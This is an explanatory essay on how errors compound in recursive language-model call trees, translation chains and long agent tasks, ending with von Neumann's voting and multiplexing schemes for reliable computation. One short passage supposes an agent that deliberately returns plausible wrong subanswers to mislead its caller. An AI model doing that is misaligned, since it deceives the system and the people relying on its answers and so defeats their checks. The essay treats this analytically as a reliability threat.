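The value of *s* depends partly on the question. In one experiment in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a model had to decide whether a set of logical conditions could all be met at once. Each call tentatively set one variable to true or false, then made another call to check whether the remaining conditions could be met. If the answer was no, the original call tried the opposite value.

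If no solution exists and either branch wrongly reports one, the caller accepts it and is wrong too, so *s* is 1. If both branches contain a solution and one wrongly reports that it has none, the caller finds the solution in the other branch and still answers correctly. A designer can lower *s* by splitting a question so that the caller has more than one way to reach the right answer.

Callers can also stop mistakes by noticing them. If a caller spots 60% of its wrong subanswers and replaces them with right ones, an *s* of 0.5 falls to 0.2. In the running example, that changes the long-run error from 91% to 4.6%. The checking doesn't have to be very good, because it happens at every level. In the logic puzzle, a caller could require any branch that reports a solution to state it, and test the stated solution against the conditions. A wrong report that no solution exists is much harder to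 catch, because there is nothing to test.

Throwing away a subtask's working can also lower *s*. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tests this on artificial arithmetic problems. During training, the value returned by a call deep inside the problem always matched the final answer. One model read the entire working, and another read only the subproblem it was currently solving. When the values no longer matched, the first model got only 7% of the answers right and gave the call's value in 93% of cases. The second model got 87% right. It couldn't learn to copy the value because it never saw the working that contained it.

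But discarding the working also removes evidence that something has gone wrong. A caller that receives only "yes" or "no" can't detect that the answer came from a misread question. Discarding the working therefore helps overall only if it would have misled the caller more often than it would have helped the caller notice an error. A designer could get some of both benefits by withholding the working from the caller and having a separate call inspect it.

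These protections work best against honest mistakes. An agent trying to mislead the caller can pick a wrong answer that looks reasonable and fits the other subanswers, so *s* may be close to 1. Then Christiano's premise that one bad decision ruins the combination becomes much more realistic. With four subanswers per call, *bs* would be close to 4, and even a very small rate of corrupted calls would grow quickly with depth.

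### Recursion against one long line of reasoning

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* argues that an unbroken line of reasoning runs the same risk as a recursive one of equal length, which is correct as a matter of counting. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves whether one solver writes them all in order or a tree of calls makes them. If every mistake is fatal and the error rate per move is the same, the two methods are equally likely to succeed.

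The experiments in the same paper are more favourable to recursion than this argument requires. They compared small models of the same size, trained on records of an exact solver's search to judge whether a player could force a win from a given position on a 4×4 Go board. The recursive model reproduced the solver's whole search for 91.8% of new positions, against 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one sequence. When the test positions needed longer searches than any in training, the scores fell to 38.5% and 1.0%.

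The arithmetic tests in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gave a similar result. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on problems whose working was no longer than in training. When the working was 25% to 50% longer, the recursive model was right 99% of the time and the single-sequence model 25%. The two papers share three authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Both papers also used tasks that split exactly into smaller tasks, and trained their models on correct examples of the splitting.

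The Go experiment also gives some evidence about whether a mistake in the search makes the final answer wrong. The single-sequence model named the right winner in 96.9% of runs, but it also gave a valid proof in only 81.6%. In about 15% of runs, it reached the right verdict through a faulty search. Some of this is probably luck or a learned shortcut, since only two verdicts were possible. The recursive model reached the right verdict through a faulty search in about 2% of runs.

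Results for general-purpose models that were not trained to recurse are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls GPT-5 was allowed to use. On a task that involved labelling and counting entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 36 with no calls, 56 with one level, and 58 with three. On questions about large collections of code, its score rose from 58 to 66 with two levels and fell back to 58 with three. Allowing Qwen3-Coder one level of calls raised its counting score from 43.5 to 48 but lowered its code score from 66 to 56. The models could use fewer levels than they were allowed, so these scores don't show how deep the runs went.

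*Think, But Don't Overthink* reports a clearer loss on the easy task of finding a phrase hidden in a long text. The model DeepSeek v3.2 found it in all 20 cases when it read the text directly, in 17 with one level of recursive calls, and in 14 with two. The drop from 17 to 14 could easily be chance, but the drop from 20 to 14 probably isn't. Another model, Kimi K2, scored 86.6 on the counting task without recursion, 60 with one level, and 55 with two.

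The argument about equally long reasoning doesn't cover these cases, because recursion made the process longer. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on average to find the phrase directly and 344.5 seconds with two levels of calls. Recursion also adds handovers, which a single line of reasoning doesn't have. At each handover, the caller has to state a subquestion and get back a usable answer. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code that would have printed the answer instead of the answer itself. The defence of recursion therefore holds best when the task needs all those steps anyway and the model has learned to split it up, and it gives no reason to split a question that the model can already answer directly.

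A model that is good at individual steps may still be unable to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on operations such as inserting one item into a list. Training on single operations barely improved its performance on long chains of them. The gap between single-step and whole-task accuracy was largest on a task whose computation branches and then merges. The model was almost perfect on single steps, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. Training on whole tasks worked much better, although accuracy still dropped sharply with length. The branching test used a different task from the chain tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

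He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound. The chance that a whole task fails is at most the single-step error rate multiplied by a factor that is at least the number of steps. The factor is larger if the whole task produces situations that are rare among the single-step questions. In the running example, a 1% error rate measured on separate, tidy questions might therefore underestimate *e*. A caller that has to reconcile four subanswers faces a different problem from a call that answers one simple question, and it may go wrong more often.

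### Mistakes that come in clusters

The calculations so far have assumed that mistakes happen independently. Mannem and colleagues assume the same about moves in a puzzle, and treat the result as an upper limit on success. They reason that if a mistake makes the next step harder, this "can only reduce the actual success rate". But at a given average error rate, this dependence between mistakes raises the chance of a run with no mistakes.

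If two steps each go wrong 10% of the time and fail independently, both are right 81% of the time. If they always fail together, both are right 90% of the time, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs.

The effect is much larger in a long process. Suppose that 1% of steps go wrong on average, but that mistakes come in unbroken runs averaging five steps. The chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is then 81%, compared with 37% if mistakes are independent. For 1,365 steps it is about 6%, compared with one in a million. This kind of clustering helps only if the aim is to avoid mistakes altogether. By contrast, when copies share errors, voting among them is less useful.

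The error rate in the formula might instead mean the chance of a mistake at a step when every earlier step was right. If that chance is constant, multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the exact probability of a run with no mistakes. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect this probability, because the run has already failed.

The puzzle calculation could still be too optimistic in two situations. The first is when a solver can recover from mistakes, but one bad move tends to lead to another, making recovery less likely. In these puzzles, a solver could waste a few moves and still succeed, since the limit was twice the length of the shortest solution. The second is when steps get harder as problems get larger. On a block-stacking puzzle, the best model solved 84% of problems with nine blocks and 75% with ten, although the shortest solutions averaged 8.6 moves for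 nine blocks and 8.4 for ten. The number of moves can't explain that drop, though with 100 problems of each size it might be chance.

Wrong answers also cluster along paths in a call tree, because a wrong subanswer can make its caller wrong, which can then make the caller above it wrong, and so on to the top. The formula's error rate *e* should therefore be the share of wrong answers among calls whose subanswers were all correct. In the running example with *s* = 0.5, *e* is 1%, but someone who graded every call would find 1.9% of them wrong, because some calls did their own part correctly but received bad subanswers. Using 1.9% as *e* would count those inherited mistakes twice and predict that the top answer is wrong 61% of the time, when the correct figure is 43%.

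## Measuring the error of one link

The formula for a tree needs two rates: *e*, a call's own error rate, and *s*, the chance that a wrong subanswer spoils the call above. Nobody can work out either rate from first principles. A chain needs only *e*, which an experimenter can measure by comparing each version of a message with the original.

### A text translated a hundred times

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced experiments of this kind in 1932 (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*). Each participant received a text from the previous participant, reproduced it and passed it on. Recent versions replace the participants with language models.

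In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news). A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split the English versions into single statements and checked each one against the original text.

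One news item, repeatedly translated through Thai, originally reported that a lorry driver was fined for dropping a load of slabs on a bend and writing off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000 after a rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the money went to a small car and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 appeared in all these versions, but it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation.

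The language made a large difference. On news texts, Llama's score for supported statements fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral's fell by 0.007 and 0.038. These averages are not suitable as error rates in the chain formula, because the decline must have slowed over time. A steady loss of 0.038 per round would reduce even a perfect score to zero within 27 rounds.

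Harder chains show the slowing clearly. When each round went through both French and Thai, with a randomly chosen model for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. The text lost an average of about 24% of its remaining score per round over the first ten rounds, but only about 0.5% per round over the last ninety. Someone who measured only the first ten rounds would badly misjudge the rest, because at 24% per round almost nothing would be left after a hundred (about one part in a trillion). Perhaps a few statements were easy enough to translate that they survived nearly every round, or perhaps the judge gave a few points to any text on roughly the right subject.

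Temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses its words, also affected how accuracy changed over repeated rounds. In a smaller test, Llama translated 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The low-temperature chain probably levelled off because it had reached a wording that came back from French unchanged.

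Mohamed and colleagues also compared a bare request to translate with stricter instructions, the strictest of which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. The model preserved more of the original as the instructions became stricter. When they asked for rephrasing instead of translation, accuracy declined more steadily and was still falling at the hundredth round.

Mixing models gave roughly the results expected from links of unequal quality. A chain through Thai that switched at random between Llama and Mistral did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. The mixed chain through French did slightly worse than either model alone.

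So *e* depends on the model, temperature, instructions and material, and a figure measured under one combination of these may be several times too high or too low for another. The models in this experiment had seven to nine billion parameters and are much less capable than current ones. Their error rates probably don't apply to newer models, but anyone testing a newer model should still check whether the early links lose more than the later ones.

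### Lost detail and steady drift

The scoring method in the translation experiment misses lost detail. It checks whether each statement in the latest version appears in the original, so a version that kept only two of the original's twenty statements would get full marks. To measure the loss, an experimenter also has to check whether each statement in the original appears in the latest version. Mohamed and colleagues measured word overlap, which partly covers this.

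Errors that all go in the same direction need to be treated separately from random ones. Suppose people pass on an estimate of a crowd's size, starting from 1,000. If each teller is off by about 1%, equally often too high and too low, the last figure will typically be off by about 10% after a hundred links. If every teller instead exaggerates by 1%, the last one will report a crowd of about 2,700. An experimenter who measured only the size of the error at one link would find 1% in both cases. Averaging ten parallel chains would cut the random error to about 3% but would not reduce the exaggeration.

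Perez and colleagues looked for this kind of drift by running 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They used six language models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, and ran every combination five times. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

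For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *c* × starting value

If *c* lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the end of one chain into the start of another brings the value closer to *I*/(1 − *c*). Perez and colleagues call this limit an attractor and 1 − *c* its strength. It works the same way as a stable error level. For example, if *I* is 70 words and *c* is 0.3, a 200-word text shrinks to 130 words after one chain and 109 after two, approaching 100. A 20-word text grows towards the same length.

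Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor under this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a link drifts less when its instructions constrain the output more. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. For one model tested at several temperatures, more randomness strengthened the pull when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text.

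A one-step test can even rank two models in the wrong order for use in a long chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

These measures concern a text's style, and a text can become more cheerful without becoming less accurate. But drift can also affect what a chain reports. Perez and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which language models passing stories along a chain favoured some of the same kinds of information as people do, including information about threats and details that fit gender stereotypes. A chain with such a preference may keep only the alarming half of a balanced report, even if every sentence it passes on is true. Related research treats drift as movement towards what the tellers already expected. This movement matters more when each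 teller also learns from the last.

### One failure rate for a long task

An AI agent that works for hours on a program has no original to copy, and often only the finished work is graded. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested how to estimate a failure rate from such grades. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a skilled person would need. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour will complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

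METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes figures that allow a check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an agent should complete half the time, called its 50% horizon, and the length that it should complete 80% of the time. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon is

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data that Ord used, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord reasonably considered close enough, given how noisy the data were.

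A constant failure rate fits a later model less well. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which would imply an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours if the failure rate were constant. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes, according to abstatisticalconsulting in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. At a constant rate, that figure would imply a 50% horizon of only 9.6 hours.

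Measurement error might explain some of the gap, since METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a curve-fitting mistake whose correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But even if 16 hours were cut by another 20%, a constant rate would still imply an 80% horizon of 4.1 hours. METR takes both horizons from a single curve fitted to all of an agent's results, so the comparison shows that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant rate allows.

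Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The curve's shape depends on a number *k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. He found that *k* was below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, which is closer to the reported figure than the 5.2 hours that a constant rate gives.

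Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant rate. He had already noticed that it did not fit human performance. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord's 2025 paper gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours. The correct figure is 0.4%, which makes his point much stronger.

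None of these curves can supply the value of *e* for a call that goes wrong about 1% of the time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of 1.7 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with *k* at 0.6 implies six seconds. Hamilton also thinks METR's own curve understates the risk of failure on short tasks, because its error rate falls toward zero as tasks get shorter, while real systems always keep some random error. His curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though METR's fits the data slightly better. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. Finding the error rate of a very reliable step requires testing that step directly.

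### Tasks that are not equally hard

Hamilton's result could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if an agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task. Half of the tasks are easy for it, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its overall 50% horizon is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, well below the 0.322 that a single constant rate would give. At eight hours the agent still succeeds 25% of the time, whereas a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give under 3%. The failure rate appears to drop because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the long tasks it completes are nearly all easy.

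METR's data contain a lot of this unevenness. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result in all six.

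Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR uses could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, with different rates for different tasks, or from tasks on which the rate rises. The ratio for Claude Mythos Preview is at most 0.19, so its figures are evidence against one constant rate shared by all tasks, but not against a constant rate within each task.

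A chain of witnesses has the same problem. Suppose a link reverses yes-or-no messages 10% of the time on average. If every message runs the same risk, 55% of messages are right after ten links. But suppose four messages in five are so simple that they always get through, and the fifth is so confusing that each link reverses it half the time. The average error per link is still 10%, but 90% of messages are right after ten links. In this second case, the listener can trust the simple messages completely and should ignore the confusing ones.

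Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, two independent runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. In Zhao's model, two runs both succeed as often as one run on tasks 2^(1/*k*) times as long. This multiple is less than two if the failure rate rises during a task (*k* > 1) and more than two if it falls.

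This method gave no support for a falling rate in METR's data. For the median leading model, the multiple was about 1.3 in METR's first set of results and 1.4 in its second, which suggests a rising rate. In the first set, the 95% intervals of all five leading models excluded a constant rate, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the second set, that comparison was possible for five models and excluded a constant rate for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, the intervals of all ten leading models in the second set included a constant rate.

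This evidence weakens the claim that agents become safer as they go, but it does not show the opposite. Zhao's method assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks does not change with length and that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun did not depend on their difficulty. A multiple below two could also mean that tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, which the author says he checked.

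Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted mistakes. The planted mistakes would help show whether an agent recovers or gets worse after reading its own errors. If it gets worse, its error rate would rise as the task goes on, however good its first step was. Zhao mentions an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, as an example of studying a long task directly, using controlled tests instead of fitting a curve to results from finished tasks.

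### Wrong answers inside a tree

Published tests of recursive systems usually give the accuracy of the final answer, sometimes at several depths. Zhang and colleagues reported these scores for different numbers of levels of calls:

| Model and task | No calls | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs in a list | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research across 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
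| Qwen3-Coder, counting entries in a list | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

More depth helped GPT-5 compare pairs, but it helped Qwen3-Coder on one task and made it worse on two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to Qwen3-Coder often writing commands that failed to run, a mistake that the calls below it repeated at greater depth. The tests were small, with 50 questions for counting and only 20 for comparing pairs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

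The first column also shows that more than half of GPT-5's improvement on comparing pairs did not come from recursion. GPT-5 scored 0.1 without the recursive set-up and 76 with it, but it reached 43.9 just by working through the list in code, without calling another model.

The final answer may also be wrong because the problem was split badly, even if every subquestion is answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 difficult problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% of them directly, 50.6% with one level of calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematical problems, recursion lowered its score from 26% to 5.6% without the hints and raised it to 32% with them. Measuring the error rate of the calls that answer subquestions would not detect bad splits, so a designer has to test the splitting separately.

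The final score also gives little information about *s*. A system might do badly at depth three because its calls often go wrong, or because they seldom go wrong but their callers don't detect the errors. Distinguishing the two requires checking what a caller does with a wrong subanswer.

Li (2026) studied a related question in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three models each tried the same 500 school mathematics problems. Li then asked each model whether each of its wrong solutions was correct and, in a separate test, asked it to check the solution and fix any errors.

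| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Recognising an error and correcting it were quite different abilities. GPT-3.5 spotted eight times the share of its own errors that Claude 3 Haiku did, but the two corrected about the same share. DeepSeek made far fewer mistakes than the others and corrected the smallest share of them, but it had only 30 wrong solutions, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Li suggests that a better model's remaining mistakes are harder to fix because more of them come from misunderstanding the problem, and fewer from arithmetic. The evidence for this is weak, because the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

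The difference between detecting and correcting errors matters in a tree. Suppose each call uses four subanswers and *s* is 0.5 without checking, so *bs* is 2. If a caller could replace every error it recognised with a right answer, *bs* would fall to 0.37 at GPT-3.5's detection rate and to 0.87 at DeepSeek's. Both are below 1, so errors would stop growing with depth. If the caller can replace only as many errors as these models corrected, *bs* stays between 1.4 and 1.7 for all three, and a deep tree still fails. A designer who measures only detection could therefore wrongly conclude that a tree is safe.

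Asking a model to check and solve a problem again may work better than asking it to correct its answer. When Li let the models do this up to three times, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its wrong solutions and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, but DeepSeek corrected only 20%. Li also reports that telling a model where its own error was made every model worse at fixing it. The paper's counts do not support this for DeepSeek, which corrected eight solutions with the hint and five without it.

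Li did not measure how often the models called a correct solution wrong. That rate matters because most subanswers in a tree are correct. Suppose that 2% of subanswers are wrong, and that a caller flags 82% of those along with 10% of the correct ones. Then only about one flag in seven is justified. If the caller replaces everything it flags, and one in ten of the replacements for correct answers is wrong, it adds about one error for every 100 subanswers and removes at most 1.6. The check would therefore help much less than one would expect from an 82% detection rate.

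All three models are old, and checking one's own schoolwork differs from checking someone else's answer within a larger problem. Li's figures are more useful as a guide to which quantities to measure than as values for the formula.

### Measuring a new system

Someone who has built a recursive system could measure how deep it can safely go as follows. The numbers are again for four subanswers per call.

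1. Collect questions from real runs. Take calls from every level of recorded call trees, since separate, tidy questions may be easier, and establish the right answers by some means other than the model under test. The grading also has to be much more accurate than the calls. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers, a true error rate of 1% will look like 3%.

2. Measure *e* by giving each call correct subanswers and counting how often it still goes wrong. A few hundred calls give only a rough figure. Three mistakes in 300 suggest an error rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. Over a chain of 100 yes-or-no links, that is the difference between being right 83% of the time and being right about half the time. Even 299 calls without a mistake only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

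3. Run each question several times, to tell random slips from questions that fail every time.

4. Plant errors to measure *s*. Replace one correct subanswer with a wrong one and count how often the call's answer is now wrong. If that share is *w*, then *s* = 1 − (1 − *w*)/(1 − *e*). Wrong answers that the model has really given are better for this than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Leave some calls unaltered, without telling the caller which, to find out how often it rejects or changes correct subanswers.

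5. Check the result against trees of different depths. Suppose that 52 of 200 planted errors lead to wrong answers and that *e* is 1%. The best estimate of *s* is then 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.32, and the long-run error could be anything from 4% to about 50%. Complete trees can narrow this down. With three levels of splitting, the lower value of *s* predicts about 14 wrong answers in 500 trees and the higher one about 29. That takes 42,500 calls, since each tree has 85. If the trees do worse than either prediction, the deeper questions may be harder, or the calls may not be failing independently.

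6. Report the spread along with the average. For yes-or-no answers, that means the number of questions that fail every time, and separate values of *e* and *s* for each kind of question. For estimates and summaries, it also means the direction of the errors and how much of the original detail is missing.

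## Building a reliable whole from unreliable parts

A designer whose tests show errors growing with depth can look for better calls or use more copies of the calls available. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what copies can achieve when every part of a machine may fail, including the parts that check for errors. Computers then ran on vacuum tubes, which sometimes failed, and he thought nerve cells probably did too. Yet computers and brains both carry out long chains of operations, in which errors ought to build up.

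Von Neumann's machines, described in lectures published in 1956, consist of simple components. Each component takes yes-or-no signals from a few input lines and sends a yes or a no along its output line. It has a probability *e* of sending the wrong signal, regardless of its inputs or what the other components do.

One of these machines is a memory, a component whose output line loops back to its own input. Once switched on, it should keep outputting "yes" forever. But each pass round the loop reverses the signal with probability *e*, so the probability that the output is still "yes" approaches one half, by the same formula as for a chain of yes-or-no witnesses. Von Neumann described the end state as irrelevance, because the output no longer depends on the original input.

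### Three copies and a vote

His remedy uses a majority component, which has three input lines and sends on whatever at least two of them carry. Let *h* be the probability that an input line carries the wrong signal. If the lines carry three different signals, one wrong signal may be enough to tip the result. The output can be wrong only if the component fails or at least one input is wrong, so its error is at most

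*e* + 3*h*

In the worst case, each layer of components triples the error from below and adds *e*, which corresponds to a *bs* of 3 in the formula for call trees.

The result is much better if the three lines carry independent copies of the same signal. The majority is then wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*h*²(1 − *h*), or if all three are, which has probability *h*³. These add up to 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The component may also reverse a right majority or, by luck, a wrong one, so the output is wrong with probability

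*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)

Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and the component that takes a majority vote among three copies fails 1% of the time. One round of voting lowers the error rate to 3.7%. A second round, among three such results, lowers it to 1.4%, and a third lowers it to 1.06%. Three rounds require 27 of the original copies.

The error stops falling when the output is as unreliable as the inputs. Setting the formula equal to *h* and solving gives the stable error level:

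*h* = 1/2 × (1 − √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)))

| Failure rate of each component (*e*) | Stable error level |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% |

When components rarely fail, repeated voting keeps the error rate of the result barely above their own failure rate. Von Neumann put it at roughly 10% for components that fail 8% of the time. The error rate climbs steeply as the failure rate approaches 1/6, and at 1/6 or above, repeated voting eventually makes the result no better than a coin toss.

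The threshold is 1/6 because of how voting and component failures change each copy's advantage over a coin toss. If a copy is right with probability 1/2 + *a*, a perfect vote among three is right with probability 1/2 + 1.5*a* − 2*a*³, so voting multiplies the advantage by at most 1.5. The component's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2*e*, as a faulty witness does. When *e* is 1/6, that factor is 2/3, which cancels the gain from voting. The threshold is close to the 17% in Prevost and Lhuilier's branching tradition, but that figure came from a different arrangement of witnesses.

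The advantage can also be negative. If each copy is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the wrong answer more secure.

### From one signal to a whole network

Voting on copies of a signal only preserves it. A useful machine also has to combine different signals, and the worst-case bound of *e* + 3*h* applies to that step. Von Neumann therefore alternated voting and combining. His construction computes every signal three times, separately, with an error of at most *h* in each copy. A majority component votes on the three copies of each signal, and a working component then combines three different voted signals.

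For small errors, the error rate after the vote is about *e* + 3*h*². The working component can triple that and add another *e*, giving about 4*e* + 9*h*². The construction can continue to any depth only if this total is at most *h*, the starting error rate. This requires *e* to be below about 0.69% by this approximation, or 0.73% by von Neumann's exact formula. At the exact limit, the error rate settles at 6%. Holding it at 2% requires each component to fail at most 0.41% of the time.

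The limit is far below 1/6 because the working steps add so many errors between votes. Von Neumann pointed out that 0.73% has no deeper significance, since a designer could raise this limit by voting more than once after each working step. The limit of 1/6 would remain, because components that fail that often cannot reduce the errors even in three copies of one signal.

The number of components is a worse problem. The three copies of a signal have to fail independently, so each needs its own copies of everything that feeds it. Each additional level therefore roughly triples the number of components. A calculation 160 steps deep, which von Neumann did not consider excessive, would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many components. That is somewhat more than the number of electrons then thought to be in the universe.

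The machine's final error rate also cannot fall below *e*, because however good the rest of the machine is, the last component produces the output and fails with probability *e*. Adding another vote does not remove this limit, since the new voter becomes the last component. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared this to the old problem of who will watch the watchman.

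### Bundles in place of single lines

Von Neumann's second design, multiplexing, removes the floor on the error rate by replacing each line with a bundle of *N* lines. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines carry "yes", and as "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. One bad component spoils only one line in thousands, so it can't ruin the answer by itself.

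Each operation then takes two stages. In the first, *N* working components act in parallel, each reading one line from every incoming bundle. This stage spreads errors, because an output line can be wrong if any input line it depends on is wrong. With bundles of five, for example, two inputs that each have one wrong line can produce an output with two wrong lines. Repeating this would soon push the bundle into the middle zone.

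The second stage is a restoring step. In the version with majority components, the machine splits each line into three, shuffles all the lines, and feeds them in threes to *N* majority components. If a fraction *h* of the lines was wrong, about 3*h*² − 2*h*³ will be wrong afterwards, apart from new failures. This helps most when about 21% of the lines are wrong, cutting that share to 11.5%. Without the shuffle, the three lines that meet at a component would all come from the same original line, so taking their majority would correct nothing.

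For his numerical results, von Neumann used a different component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and sends "no" only when both are "yes". With NAND gates, multiplexing works only if *e* is below 1.07%, and he calculated its performance for an *e* of 0.5%. A bundle of 1,000 lines then malfunctions in about 3% of operations, one of 5,000 lines in about six per million, and one of 10,000 lines in about three per ten billion. An editor of the lectures recalculated these values, which are somewhat worse than von Neumann's own.

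He applied the results to two machines:

1. **A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes.** Each tube acts every five millionths of a second, and the owner wants eight hours between errors. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations, so an operation may malfunction about seven times in 10^14. Von Neumann found that this takes bundles of 14,000 lines. With 25% more lines, the machine would be 1,600 times as reliable.
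2. **The human nervous system.** He assumed 10^13 basic units, each acting ten times a second, and one serious error in 10,000 years. That allows one malfunction in about 3 × 10^25 operations, which takes bundles of 28,000 lines.

With the editor's corrected formula, these sizes change only to about 14,200 and 28,800. The second machine has to be more than a trillion times as reliable as the first per operation, yet its bundles are only twice as thick. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, gives the general rule that the number of unreliable components needed to replace a circuit of *n* perfect ones grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, so depth no longer makes the number grow explosively.

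Still, the method needs a lot of redundancy from the start. Each original component becomes 3*N* components, or 42,000 for the vacuum-tube computer, which von Neumann called impractical with the technology of the time. He thought such numbers might be practical for nerve cells, though he doubted that the brain follows so rigid a plan. The bundles have to be so thick partly because the restoring components fail as often as the working ones, and a designer with dependable voters needs far fewer copies.

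Whoever uses the machine must also turn the final bundle into a single yes or no. If a single component does this, the machine's error rate again can't fall below that component's own. Multiplexing therefore protects every step before this last reading, which needs a very reliable reader.

### Limits that no design can beat

Von Neumann's threshold of 1/6 concerned majority voting. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other use of three-input components can do better, at least in formulas. A formula is an arrangement in which each component's output goes to only one other component. A call tree has the same shape, since each call reports to a single caller.

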